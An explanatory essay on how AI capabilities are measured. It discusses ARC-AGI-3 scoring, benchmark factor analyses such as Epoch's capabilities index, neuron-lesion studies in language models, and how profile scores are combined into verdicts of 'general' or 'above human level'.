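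The score for each level compares the player's actions with those of a fairly efficient person seeing the game for the first time:

level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

If the person needs 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The score can rise slightly above 100% if the model needs fewer actions than the person. Later levels count for more, because players can sometimes finish the first one by luck.

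Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports results released on 4 December. Beside the earlier ones, they show how quickly the tests have fallen:

| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20% in the 2020 competition | 53.5% in the 2024 competition |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24% in the 2025 competition | 91.25% in the 2026 competition |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% for Opus 4.6 at launch | 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026 |

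After the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of only 0.43% and 0.18%. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives it 99.9% under the more favourable of two test conditions. In a run under those conditions, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that machines would still need many more actions than people even when they solved a game.

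ARC Prize doesn't call Astra artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It had said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence, so it doesn't seem to have changed its standard in response to the result.

A stronger reason for caution is that the score measures efficiency only in actions. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in the test, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, so people were still far more efficient in dollars. The score also leaves out what a player learned beforehand, which Chollet's definition includes. Training can matter a great deal. When Google's Gemini 3 solved puzzles from the earlier tests, its reasoning used the correct ARC colours for numbers, though nobody had told it the colour code.

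ARC also depends on people more than its definition suggests. Ten members of the public try each game, and the designers use it only if at least two finish it. The test can therefore show that a machine plays these games more efficiently than people, but not that it can solve games no person can.

### Abilities that people lack

Researchers who study animals have faced this problem for much longer. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, buries pine seeds in thousands of places in autumn and finds many of them again months later. Most people would do very badly at this task, yet the bird would score zero on a memory test that uses lists of words. According to Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World*, researchers have judged animals by human standards openly, by comparing them with children, and less openly, by choosing tasks that suit human strengths such as hand-eye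 coordination.

Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, go further and argue that "intelligence" is just a label for a collection of traits that helped our ancestors succeed. People apply it when an animal solves a problem in a way that surprises them. A California ground squirrel seems clever when it chews old snakeskin and rubs it on its fur to disguise its scent, but stupid when it freezes in front of a car, although keeping still protects it from its natural predators.

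Human expectations do influence which behaviour gets called intelligent. But a researcher can measure whether a nutcracker finds the seeds it has stored without deciding whether the bird is intelligent. Tests of machines should therefore include tasks that people can't do or would never attempt.

Kelly's essay lists some possible minds with unusual abilities, including minds that copy themselves exactly, stay connected to their copies or never forget anything. Some of these abilities now exist in working systems. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that runs an openly available language model as several independent agents. For ARC-AGI-2, the agents write and test solutions in separate workspaces, and another process inspects and revises their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, one version of the system changes the model's weights, the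 numbers that store what it has learned, after six hours. A person taking an exam cannot work as several identical copies or replace their brain partway through.

A profile based on single attempts doesn't show how much a model would gain from being copied. Suppose two models each solve 30% of a set of puzzles on one attempt, and a program can recognise a correct answer. The first model has a 30% chance of solving each puzzle, so if ten copies try independently, at least one will succeed on about 97% of the puzzles (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The second model has a 60% chance on half of the puzzles and no chance on the rest, so ten copies will solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% in total.

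A tester who leaves out copying can't predict what a system will achieve, whether copying is called an ability or a resource, like a large staff. The comparison with a staff is imperfect, because a copied model immediately has all the original's knowledge, while a company can't give a new employee everything its best employee knows.

Recall of text is another candidate category. Kelly mentions that a search engine can memorise every word on six billion web pages, which no human can do. A language model doesn't keep a complete copy of its training text, so exact lookup and recall from training would need separate scores. DeepMind's researchers accept that machines may have processes people lack, but none of their ten faculties covers copying or running in parallel.

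### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

Even a test of an ability that people do have may measure something else in a machine. Desmond and Haslam give the example of a sea otter that uses tools. In people, skilful tool use is a good sign of planning, counting and self-control, because these develop together during childhood. But the otter's tool use does not show that it can count.

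In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. It has measurement invariance across two groups if members of either group with the same ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly. Without invariance, the same total score can reflect different levels of ability in the two groups.

A reasoning test could present some problems in words and others in pictures. People might get 70% right in either form, while a machine gets 90% right in words and 40% in pictures. The machine would average 80%, above people, if eight of every ten problems were in words, but only 50%, below people, if eight were in pictures. Leading models' results on Raven's matrices followed a similar pattern.

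In a more recent example, models played the same ARC-AGI-3 games under two sets of conditions. Under the standard conditions, a model keeps only its own notes from one move to the next. Under the second set, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and the software condenses conversations that grow too long. Astra's best score was 62.7% under the first and 99.9% under the second. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first of six levels under the standard conditions, but Sol solved all six with these two settings on.

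People automatically remember what they were thinking a moment ago. A test that deletes a machine's thoughts between moves therefore partly measures its note-taking, which the same game doesn't measure in people. ARC Prize defends the standard set-up by arguing that it treats all companies' models alike and that a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it. Both are good reasons to keep it as one condition, but someone who wants to know how well Astra can learn a new game should give more weight to the second score.

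Some failures are not due to the test. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports how models performed with special software that researchers wrote to help them play. On one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with the software, so it could evidently perceive and control the game. On another, it scored 0% with or without the software. The researchers had written the software with some of the public games in mind, so much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% score may have been their own.

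These comparisons test construct validity by changing one condition at a time. They don't establish invariance, which requires checking whether each question is equally hard for people and machines of the same overall ability. That is difficult with language models because there are far fewer of them than people, and many are closely related. Ten models that come from the same company and share most of their training data can't count as ten independent test takers.

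### The case for a human reference point

The usual defence of human categories is practical. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, thinks general intelligence has no necessary connection with human characteristics. But he says researchers focus on the human level because it gives them a concrete target and makes systems easier to evaluate and compare. People also need to compare machines with the workers they might replace, as when an employer decides whether a program can do a bookkeeper's work.

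The target for machine intelligence is loosely defined. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the Turing test, long the main benchmark, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine must resemble a person to pass, so one that answers too quickly or too well may fail. Other standards have changed as machines met them. People once regarded chess as a mark of high intelligence, but few do now that machines win.

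The employer's need is also a reason to test machines on human tasks, but not necessarily on human abilities. A bookkeeper's job sets what the accounts must contain at the end of the month, but it doesn't require whoever prepares them to have a good working memory. A program that is slightly worse than a bookkeeper but can run as 500 copies might also replace more people than a better program that can't.

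A human profile is an even poorer guide to how dangerous a machine is. Desmond and Haslam point out that a virus halted much of the world's travel in 2020 without any notion of what humans are. It would have scored zero on every intelligence test. In a work that Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that people who expect machines to become just like us before they surpass us may be caught off guard. A system could far exceed human ability in several dangerous respects and still make mistakes in counting.

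People must still decide what to protect, such as hospitals, bank accounts and elections, so the reference point will always be partly human. But to test whether a program could break into a hospital's computers, a tester should run as many copies of it as an attacker could afford, and doesn't first need to compare its working memory with a person's.

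## Do a machine's abilities rise and fall together?

Testers would save a lot of work if a program's scores in mathematics and programming predicted whether it could break into a hospital's computers. The scores can predict this only if abilities rise and fall together across machines, so that a machine that beats another at one thing usually beats it at the rest. If they do, one number per machine would capture most of the differences between machines, and if they don't, testers need a profile of each machine's abilities across domains.

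### One scale for many benchmarks

The practical case for a single scale is that benchmarks wear out quickly. Early language models all score near zero on a hard benchmark, and recent ones all score near 100% on an easy one, so no single test can compare a model from 2020 with one from 2026. The research group Epoch AI therefore publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

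expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the item-response formula with a slope added and whole benchmarks in place of single tasks. Capability is the model's ECI, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. The slope determines how sharply scores rise around 50%, the expected score when capability equals difficulty. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI might both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

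Epoch estimates the difficulties from model scores, using models tested on several benchmarks to link one benchmark to another. Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 130, and every slope is 0.1. A model that scores 73% on it has a capability of 140. If the same model scores 27% on a new benchmark, the new benchmark's difficulty is 150. A second model that scores 50% on the new benchmark then has a capability of 150, and the formula predicts that it would score 88% on the old one, on which it has never been tested. In practice, Epoch estimates all these numbers at once.

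Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. Epoch says that a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of the intervals comes from the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. This objection is a good reason for caution about the size of the gap between two models, but it largely leaves their ranking intact.

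The formula fits the data well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied an earlier version to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, although only about a fifth of the possible scores existed. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Outside the benchmarks, the index also predicts how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It accounted for 85% of the variation in these time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data.

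A simpler calculation gives a similar result. Epoch AI ranked the models on each benchmark, and the median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two in mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. A model that is better than another at mathematics is therefore probably better at programming too.

### What the second dimension captures

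Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to find out how much a single dimension leaves unexplained. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation among models as possible, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first of these sums, or components, captured about half the variation. All its weights were positive, and the twelve largest lay between 0.19 and 0.30, so no single type of test dominated it.

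The second component had positive weights for tests of long computer tasks, and negative weights for tests of video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the article's author recognised the pattern at once as typical of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

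This component was only borderline significant, but the pattern has partly lasted. In *Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026)*, recent Claude models still do better at software engineering than their general index predicts. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general level. (These comparisons can't show whether machines are improving faster at mathematics than at programming, because Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace.)

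The article on Claudiness offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability helps with all of them. In a "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The article treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

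### Other factor analyses

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes how the first studies of this kind disagreed. In 2023 Ryan Burnell, who later led DeepMind's work on the ten faculties, and colleagues found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Their statistical model fitted poorly, which they expected with so few language models to analyse. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one general factor in a much larger sample, and preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence. That same year, Ruan and colleagues used three components and the results of weaker models to predict how strong models would do on complex tasks.

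*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) both support a large general factor. Kearns's own analysis also supported one at first.

| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 34 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | General factor with 66% of the variation |
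| Ruan and colleagues, 2024 | 77 | 7 | First component with about 80% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | General factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component with 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Largest factor with 72% of the variation that the tests share |

These percentages are all higher than the 40% to 60% that Krakauer gives as typical for people, but they aren't strictly comparable, because a first component accounts for a larger share of the variation when there are fewer tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the share is 60% with five tests but only 51% with forty. Epoch's figure of about half comes from a large and varied set of benchmarks, so it may be closer to the truth than Krakauer's 90%.

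The number of factors also depends on the analyst's choices. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports eight skills, but its method extracted eight factors and then rotated them so that each test depended mainly on a few. As in Thurstone's point about arrows and axes, this kind of rotation tends to break up a general factor even when one would describe the scores well. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to the tests, because factor analysis can only find the structure of abilities if the tests cover most of them. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that broad for people.

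Krakauer also reports that the general factor has weakened. On four tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. The tests had also become easy for the newer models, and when every model scores near the top, their ranking depends on small errors and correlations fall.

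### Why the correlations may be too high

A common cause can make unrelated abilities correlate. For example, four small models might score 20 or 40 in mathematics and 20 or 40 in poetry, and four large models 60 or 80 in each, with every combination of scores appearing once. The correlation between mathematics and poetry would be zero within each group but 0.8 across all eight models, because the large models score higher in both. Training effort and release date can have the same effect. Epoch warns about this, since a model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test.

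Kearns tested the effect of model size on a collection of language puzzles called BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between puzzles was 0.64, and fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted. Some pairs became slightly negatively correlated. Krakauer removed the effect of release date instead, and the first component shrank from 90% to 77%. So size and release date explain some of the agreement but leave much of it unexplained.

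The correlation that remains after controlling for size could still come from differences in training. Size alone accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variation on Kearns's individual puzzles, and two models of the same size may have had very different amounts of training. Controlling for size may also remove too much. If a larger network is better at everything because it has more general ability, its size is part of the explanation and should not be subtracted.

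Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. In a model of the scores that included size, the factor with 72% of the shared variation was replaced by two with 41% and 36%. But that model also assumed S-shaped curves instead of straight lines. A model with the curves but without size gave almost the same result, with factors of 41% and 37%, so the split seems to come mainly from the curves.

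Near copies of models can distort a correlation in either direction. Thousands of public models are slightly altered versions of a few originals. If one original is good at everything and another is bad at everything, a thousand copies of each will produce a correlation close to 1, even though the sample contains only two distinct models. If one original is good at programming and the other at vision, the correlation will be close to −1. Ilić and Gignac dealt with this by cutting a list of 3,862 models to 591, and the average correlation in the remaining set was still 0.73. Copies are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the general factor, but they make large samples look more reliable than they are.

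The third objection concerns the choice of benchmarks, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Several tests of similar skills will correlate highly and enlarge the first component, even if some untested ability is unrelated to that component. Splitting a benchmark into two halves also gives it about double the weight without adding any questions.

Models' scores on an unusual test can have little relation to their scores on standard benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices with images, and the scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be much higher. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a correlation of 0.68 between programming and mathematics also holds between mathematics and reading a diagram.

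### The same order, but an uneven profile

Even a perfect general factor wouldn't mean that machines are equally good at everything by human standards. Here are three invented models and an average person:

| | Hard mathematics | Questions about short stories | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 72 | 10 |
| Model B | 80 | 76 | 20 |
| Model C | 90 | 80 | 30 |
| Average person | 20 | 75 | 90 |

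The three models rank in the same order on every test, with equal steps between them, so every correlation between tests is exactly 1. A single factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet all three score at least 50 points above the person in mathematics and at least 60 points below in picture puzzles.

The correlation doesn't capture this because calculating it starts with subtracting the models' average on each test, which removes the gap between models and people. The ECI formula has a similar effect. Epoch AI points out that the index reflects what is hard for AI systems, so a benchmark on which every model does badly gets a high difficulty even if a child could do it.

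Models can also have almost flat profiles, relative to a person's, without a general factor. Suppose a person scores 50 on each of two tests, and four models score 51 and 51, 51 and 49, 49 and 51, and 49 and 49. The correlation between the two tests across the models is zero, so there is no general factor, but every model scores within one point of the person on both tests.

A profile is therefore still needed when there is a strong general factor, but one profile may be enough for many models. Someone with the table above who learned that a fourth model scored 85 in mathematics could fill in 78 for stories and 25 for puzzles. The six systems in the Cambridge study are a real example, since their profiles had much the same shape.

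Haznitrama and colleagues found both patterns. They adapted three tests that psychologists use with patients. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid opening a box that can't contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their moves, so remembering was the hard part for them. The models always had the full record, but several scored near zero on the harder version with pictures. In one condition, adding text to the pictures raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. Most of the models had trouble in different places from people, yet across all ten, the average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with general benchmark performance.

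### Disabling parts of a network

Gardner gave more weight to evidence from brain damage than to correlations. Researchers can deliberately damage a language model by disabling some of its artificial neurons, small units that each pass on a number. They set a neuron's number to zero and see which abilities fail.

In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling 1.1% of a model's neurons, chosen for their role in grammar, changed the grammatical category of the next word in 41.2% of cases. Disabling the same number of random neurons changed it in 3.6%. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports a smaller effect. Disabling the 1% of units most involved in a given grammatical rule lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units.

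These comparisons show that the chosen neurons matter for grammar, but those neurons may matter just as much for every other ability. Showing that two abilities depend on separate mechanisms requires a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage removes ability A but spares B, and another does the reverse. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a double dissociation between language and physical reasoning.

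In one example from the same study, the model was asked about a rubber band left in a hot car. With its language neurons disabled, it correctly explained that the rubber would pull back less strongly, but made grammatical errors. Disabling the neurons for physical reasoning instead left its grammar intact but made it get the physics wrong. This resembles the case of Shebalin, the composer who lost language but kept his musical ability.

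Another double dissociation fits Gardner's theory less well. *How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) describes a test with texts that share an abstract pattern, such as a tipping point, but come from different fields. Disabling about 4% of the neurons left the model unable to identify the pattern, though it could still name the field. Disabling a different set had the opposite effect. The model used the same tipping-point neurons for texts on several topics and in several languages, so its mechanism for this abstract relationship didn't depend on the content. Gardner found it hard to explain how people see analogies between distant subjects, because he divides the mind mainly by content.

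There is also evidence for a common core. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) traced the parts of a small model that six tasks depend on and found 17 components common to all six. Fourteen of these were large blocks of neurons, though, and two tasks may use different neurons in the same block. The overlap was much smaller at the level of single neurons. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026), disabling neurons that text and vision models share reduced three vision models' performance on multi-step problems to zero, while disabling the same number of random neurons caused only a moderate drop.

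A score of zero may simply mean that the model is broken. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) notes that some neurons produce values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Setting one of them to zero can disrupt the whole network, so two abilities failing together doesn't show that they rely on the same mechanism. As better controls, *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) proposes increasing the damage in small steps and comparing different kinds of damage that do equal harm to the model's overall performance.

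The double dissociations are less open to this objection, because a broken model would do badly at both physics and grammar. They are evidence that at least some abilities rely on partly separate mechanisms. But they don't contradict the general factor, just as they don't in people, since a larger network with more training may have better neurons for grammar and better neurons for physics.

### Systems with only one ability

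The clearest exceptions to the general factor are specialised machines that the analysis leaves out. AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, played the board game Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an index, which excludes the chess program Stockfish because it can't take language tests. Epoch notes that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own domain.

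Adding one such system can reverse the correlation. Suppose four language models score 10, 20, 30 and 40 in chess and 20, 40, 60 and 80 in reading. The correlation is 1, but adding an engine that scores 100 in chess and 0 in reading changes it to −0.45. Both figures are correct, but they describe different populations. The general factor applies to models that developers train on text from many subjects and sell for general use.

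Language models are also specialised to different degrees. Some developers sell models mainly for programming, and a buyer who relied on their programming scores might overestimate their knowledge of history.

### What would settle the question

More ordinary benchmark scores won't distinguish the deep world from the contingent one, because both predict positive correlations. The article on Claudiness suggests testing models on something unusual that none of them has seen, and checking whether the general factor predicts the results, though outsiders don't know what a model has seen. The test would be most informative with unrelated models of similar size, age and training effort. If they still ranked in much the same order as on mathematics, it would be hard to attribute the correlation to size, copies or the choice of benchmarks.

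That would still leave the possibility that developers had worked on everything at once. A developer could test this by making several copies of one model, training each copy further in a single domain, such as mathematics, music theory or negotiation, and then testing every copy in every domain with new questions. If the copy trained in mathematics improved at negotiation nearly as much as the copy trained in negotiation, a single ability would best explain the result. If each copy improved only in its own domain, the general factor would mostly reflect what developers had chosen to work on. The result would probably lie somewhere in between and might vary between pairs of domains. For example, training in mathematics may improve a model's physics but not its music. A table of how much each kind of training helps in each domain would then be more useful than a single number or a list of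 separate intelligences.

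## Combining breadth and depth into one verdict

To judge from a profile whether a machine is "general" or "above human level", someone has to decide how much each score counts, how many low scores are acceptable, and whether a high score can make up for a low one. People who make these choices differently can reach opposite verdicts, even if they agree that every score is accurate.

### The Levels of AGI

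Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compared nine definitions of AGI and proposed a grid instead of a single finishing line. One side of the grid is performance, or depth, and the other is generality, or breadth. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general one does a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. The general column was mostly empty in 2023:

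| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Pocket calculator | People doing small tasks through a website |
| 1: Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | Median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
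| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None |

Stockfish seems to belong at level 5, since it is rated about 750 Elo points above the best human. A calculator also beats everyone at multiplication, but it gets level 0 because "Levels of AGI" doesn't count it as AI. The levels above 0 therefore compare only programs that people already agree to call AI.

Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold above the world's top scientists at predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The rating depends on how the task is worded. If the task is to find out a protein's shape by any method, AlphaFold is not necessarily superhuman, because scientists usually measure the shape in a laboratory, and a good measurement is still more trustworthy than a prediction.

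GPT-6 Astra, a current language model, is harder to place. It solves mathematics problems that defeat nearly everyone, and it learned the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games with fewer actions than the human baseline. Level 2 in the general column seems reasonable, and perhaps too low. However, Morris and colleagues stress that a general system should also know when to ask for help. When Astra can't answer a factual question correctly, it gives a wrong answer about half the time instead of admitting ignorance. Someone who treats this ability as required could keep Astra at level 1, but Morris and colleagues leave open whether any task should be required.

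The column headings are also disputed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the grid has only two categories, and they grade generality by the number and diversity of tasks a system masters. The original grid puts AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi, in the same box as Stockfish, which plays only chess.

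### How many tasks are "most"

A general system earns a level by performing at that level on most mental tasks. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, and they don't give a figure. The figure can decide the verdict. Suppose a system reaches levels 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 on nine tasks, and does worse than an unskilled person on the tenth:

| Share of tasks required | Verdict |
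|---|---|
| 60% | Expert AGI |
| 80% | Competent AGI |
| 90% | Emerging AGI |
| 100% | Below every level of AGI |

Which tasks the system fails also matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a system better than people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the remaining 20%. Few employers will care if the system is bad at writing limericks and identifying birds, but if it is bad at remembering instructions and noticing mistakes, it may be unusable for most jobs.

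The standard is higher than it looks because the percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill, so a program's legal work is compared with that of lawyers and its translations with those of translators. A lawyer who speaks one language and can't program would fail most items on a long list of such skills. If the list contains many specialised tasks, no human is a Competent AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that the scheme has no fixed procedure for revising its levels or benchmarks.

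In Google DeepMind's later framework, Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris, describe one system above the human median in all ten faculties and another at the 99th percentile in all ten. The framework has no "most tasks" rule. They think a serious weakness in even one faculty will probably leave a system unable to do some real tasks that most people can do. They also considered a stricter test, in which the system must equal or beat the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty in an estimate of a maximum is hard to determine.

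"Above human level" has the same ambiguity. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) calls an AI "supercompetent" if it beats every human in every productive domain, and "minimal AGI" if its capabilities match the average of some mix of people. A machine that is better at mathematics than anyone alive but worse than most people at reading diagrams fits neither definition.

### Averages, products and minimums

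The verdict on GPT-5 depends heavily on the rule for combining its scores. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave it ten scores based on tests of human abilities. Out of ten, these were 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3, with the zero for storing new long-term memories.

The arithmetic mean of the ten scores is 57%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product, is 0% because a single zero makes the product zero. The minimum is also 0%.

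Each rule implies a different view of how abilities work together. The arithmetic mean treats them as interchangeable, so two extra points in hearing make up for two lost points in reasoning. The minimum treats the weakest ability as a bottleneck, so improving the others doesn't raise the result until the weakest improves. The geometric mean allows some compensation, but less and less as a score approaches zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, yet they add up the scores, which lets strength in one ability offset weakness in another. They warn that the total can mislead.

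The zero itself is a problem for the geometric mean. A test with ten tasks can't tell a model that never succeeds from one that succeeds 5% of the time, because the second model will still fail all ten tasks in about 60% of attempts (0.95¹⁰). The harmonic mean, which divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, has the same weakness to a greater degree. Here are the totals if GPT-5's memory storage had been slightly better than zero:

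| Storage score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.0001% | 57% | 15% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 57% | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 58% | 49% | 37% | 10% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | 49% | 30% |

The arithmetic mean barely changes when a machine that remembers nothing starts to remember something, which is surely wrong. But the geometric mean rises by 15 points for an improvement that nobody could detect. It also implies, implausibly, that raising storage from 1% to 2% is worth as much as raising vision from 40% to 80%, since doubling any score multiplies the total by the same amount.

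### A sliding scale between the rules

Fares Fourati proposed a way to avoid choosing one rule in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. It uses the generalised mean, which has an adjustable exponent p:

total = (average of each score^p)^(1/p)

The formula gives the arithmetic mean when the exponent p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. For scores of 90 and 10, the arithmetic mean is 50, the geometric mean is 30, the harmonic mean is 18 and the minimum is 10.

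Fourati calculates the total for every exponent from −1 to 1 and averages the results. This average is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, compared with arithmetic means of 27% and 58% in the same paper. (The 58% is one point above the published total for GPT-5.) An even profile would have the same total at every exponent, so a steep fall in the total as the exponent decreases shows that a system relies on a few strong domains.

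But this method replaces one choice with two others. Fourati considers the range from −1 to 1 a moderate compromise. The formula also needs a floor to replace zeros, which the paper sets at one millionth. With a floor of 1%, the published scores give GPT-5 about 36% instead of 23%.

Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to the model's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where two versions scored 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles solved depends on how hard the puzzles are, and results on easier puzzles could have matched the 58% equally well.

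Fourati also applies the geometric mean inside the domains, each of which combines several smaller tests. GPT-5's reasoning score then falls from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if every smaller test counts equally, and its hearing score falls from 60% to nearly zero. Fourati concludes that even 24% is optimistic. The results could also mean that the strict rules become unreasonable when the domains are small enough. Someone who can't keep a beat would get zero for rhythm, and therefore for hearing, despite understanding every word of a conversation. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and recommends publishing the arithmetic mean as well.

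*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) keeps the idea of a bottleneck but sets a separate pass mark for each family of abilities, such as memory or tool use. A system reaches a level only if its worst result in every family clears that family's mark. The mark can be low for rhythm and high for reasoning, but somebody has to justify each one.

### Where one domain ends

Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten domains equally to reward breadth. Equal weights depend on how someone has divided the abilities, so they are less neutral than they look.

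If storage and retrieval were combined into one memory domain, scored as their average, GPT-5's total across the nine domains would be 61%. Its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54%, because the zero for storage would be averaged into a score of 2 out of 10. If storage were instead split into two domains, one for facts and one for events, GPT-5 would score zero in both and its total would fall to 52%. Splitting mathematics instead into two domains, both with full marks, would raise the total to 61%.

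When a domain is split in two, an analyst can keep the arithmetic mean from changing by dividing the domain's old weight between the halves. The minimum and the geometric mean can still fall, because a weakness hidden in the larger domain's score can become a separate score of zero.

Weighting abilities by economic use avoids treating them all as equally important. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, publishes separate indexes for fields such as law and finance. The firm says the weights reflect how often each capability appears in real tasks in that field. Using business software counts for 35% of the strategy and operations index but only 5% of the legal one.

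Two indexes can rank the same models differently and both be right for their purpose. Suppose one model scores 80 for knowledge of the field and 40 for using software, another scores the reverse, and they are equal at everything else. The first model leads by 10 points in the legal index, where knowledge counts for 30%. The second leads by 4 points in strategy and operations, where knowledge counts for 25%.

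Frequency isn't the same as importance, though. A pharmacist rarely meets a fatal combination of drugs, but catching one matters more than getting a thousand routine labels right. In the healthcare index, avoiding invented doses and drug interactions counts for only 10% of the score, so a model could lose all ten points and still outscore a safer one by writing better paperwork.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

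The same firm's general index is a weighted arithmetic mean of nine tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the weights in version 5.0:

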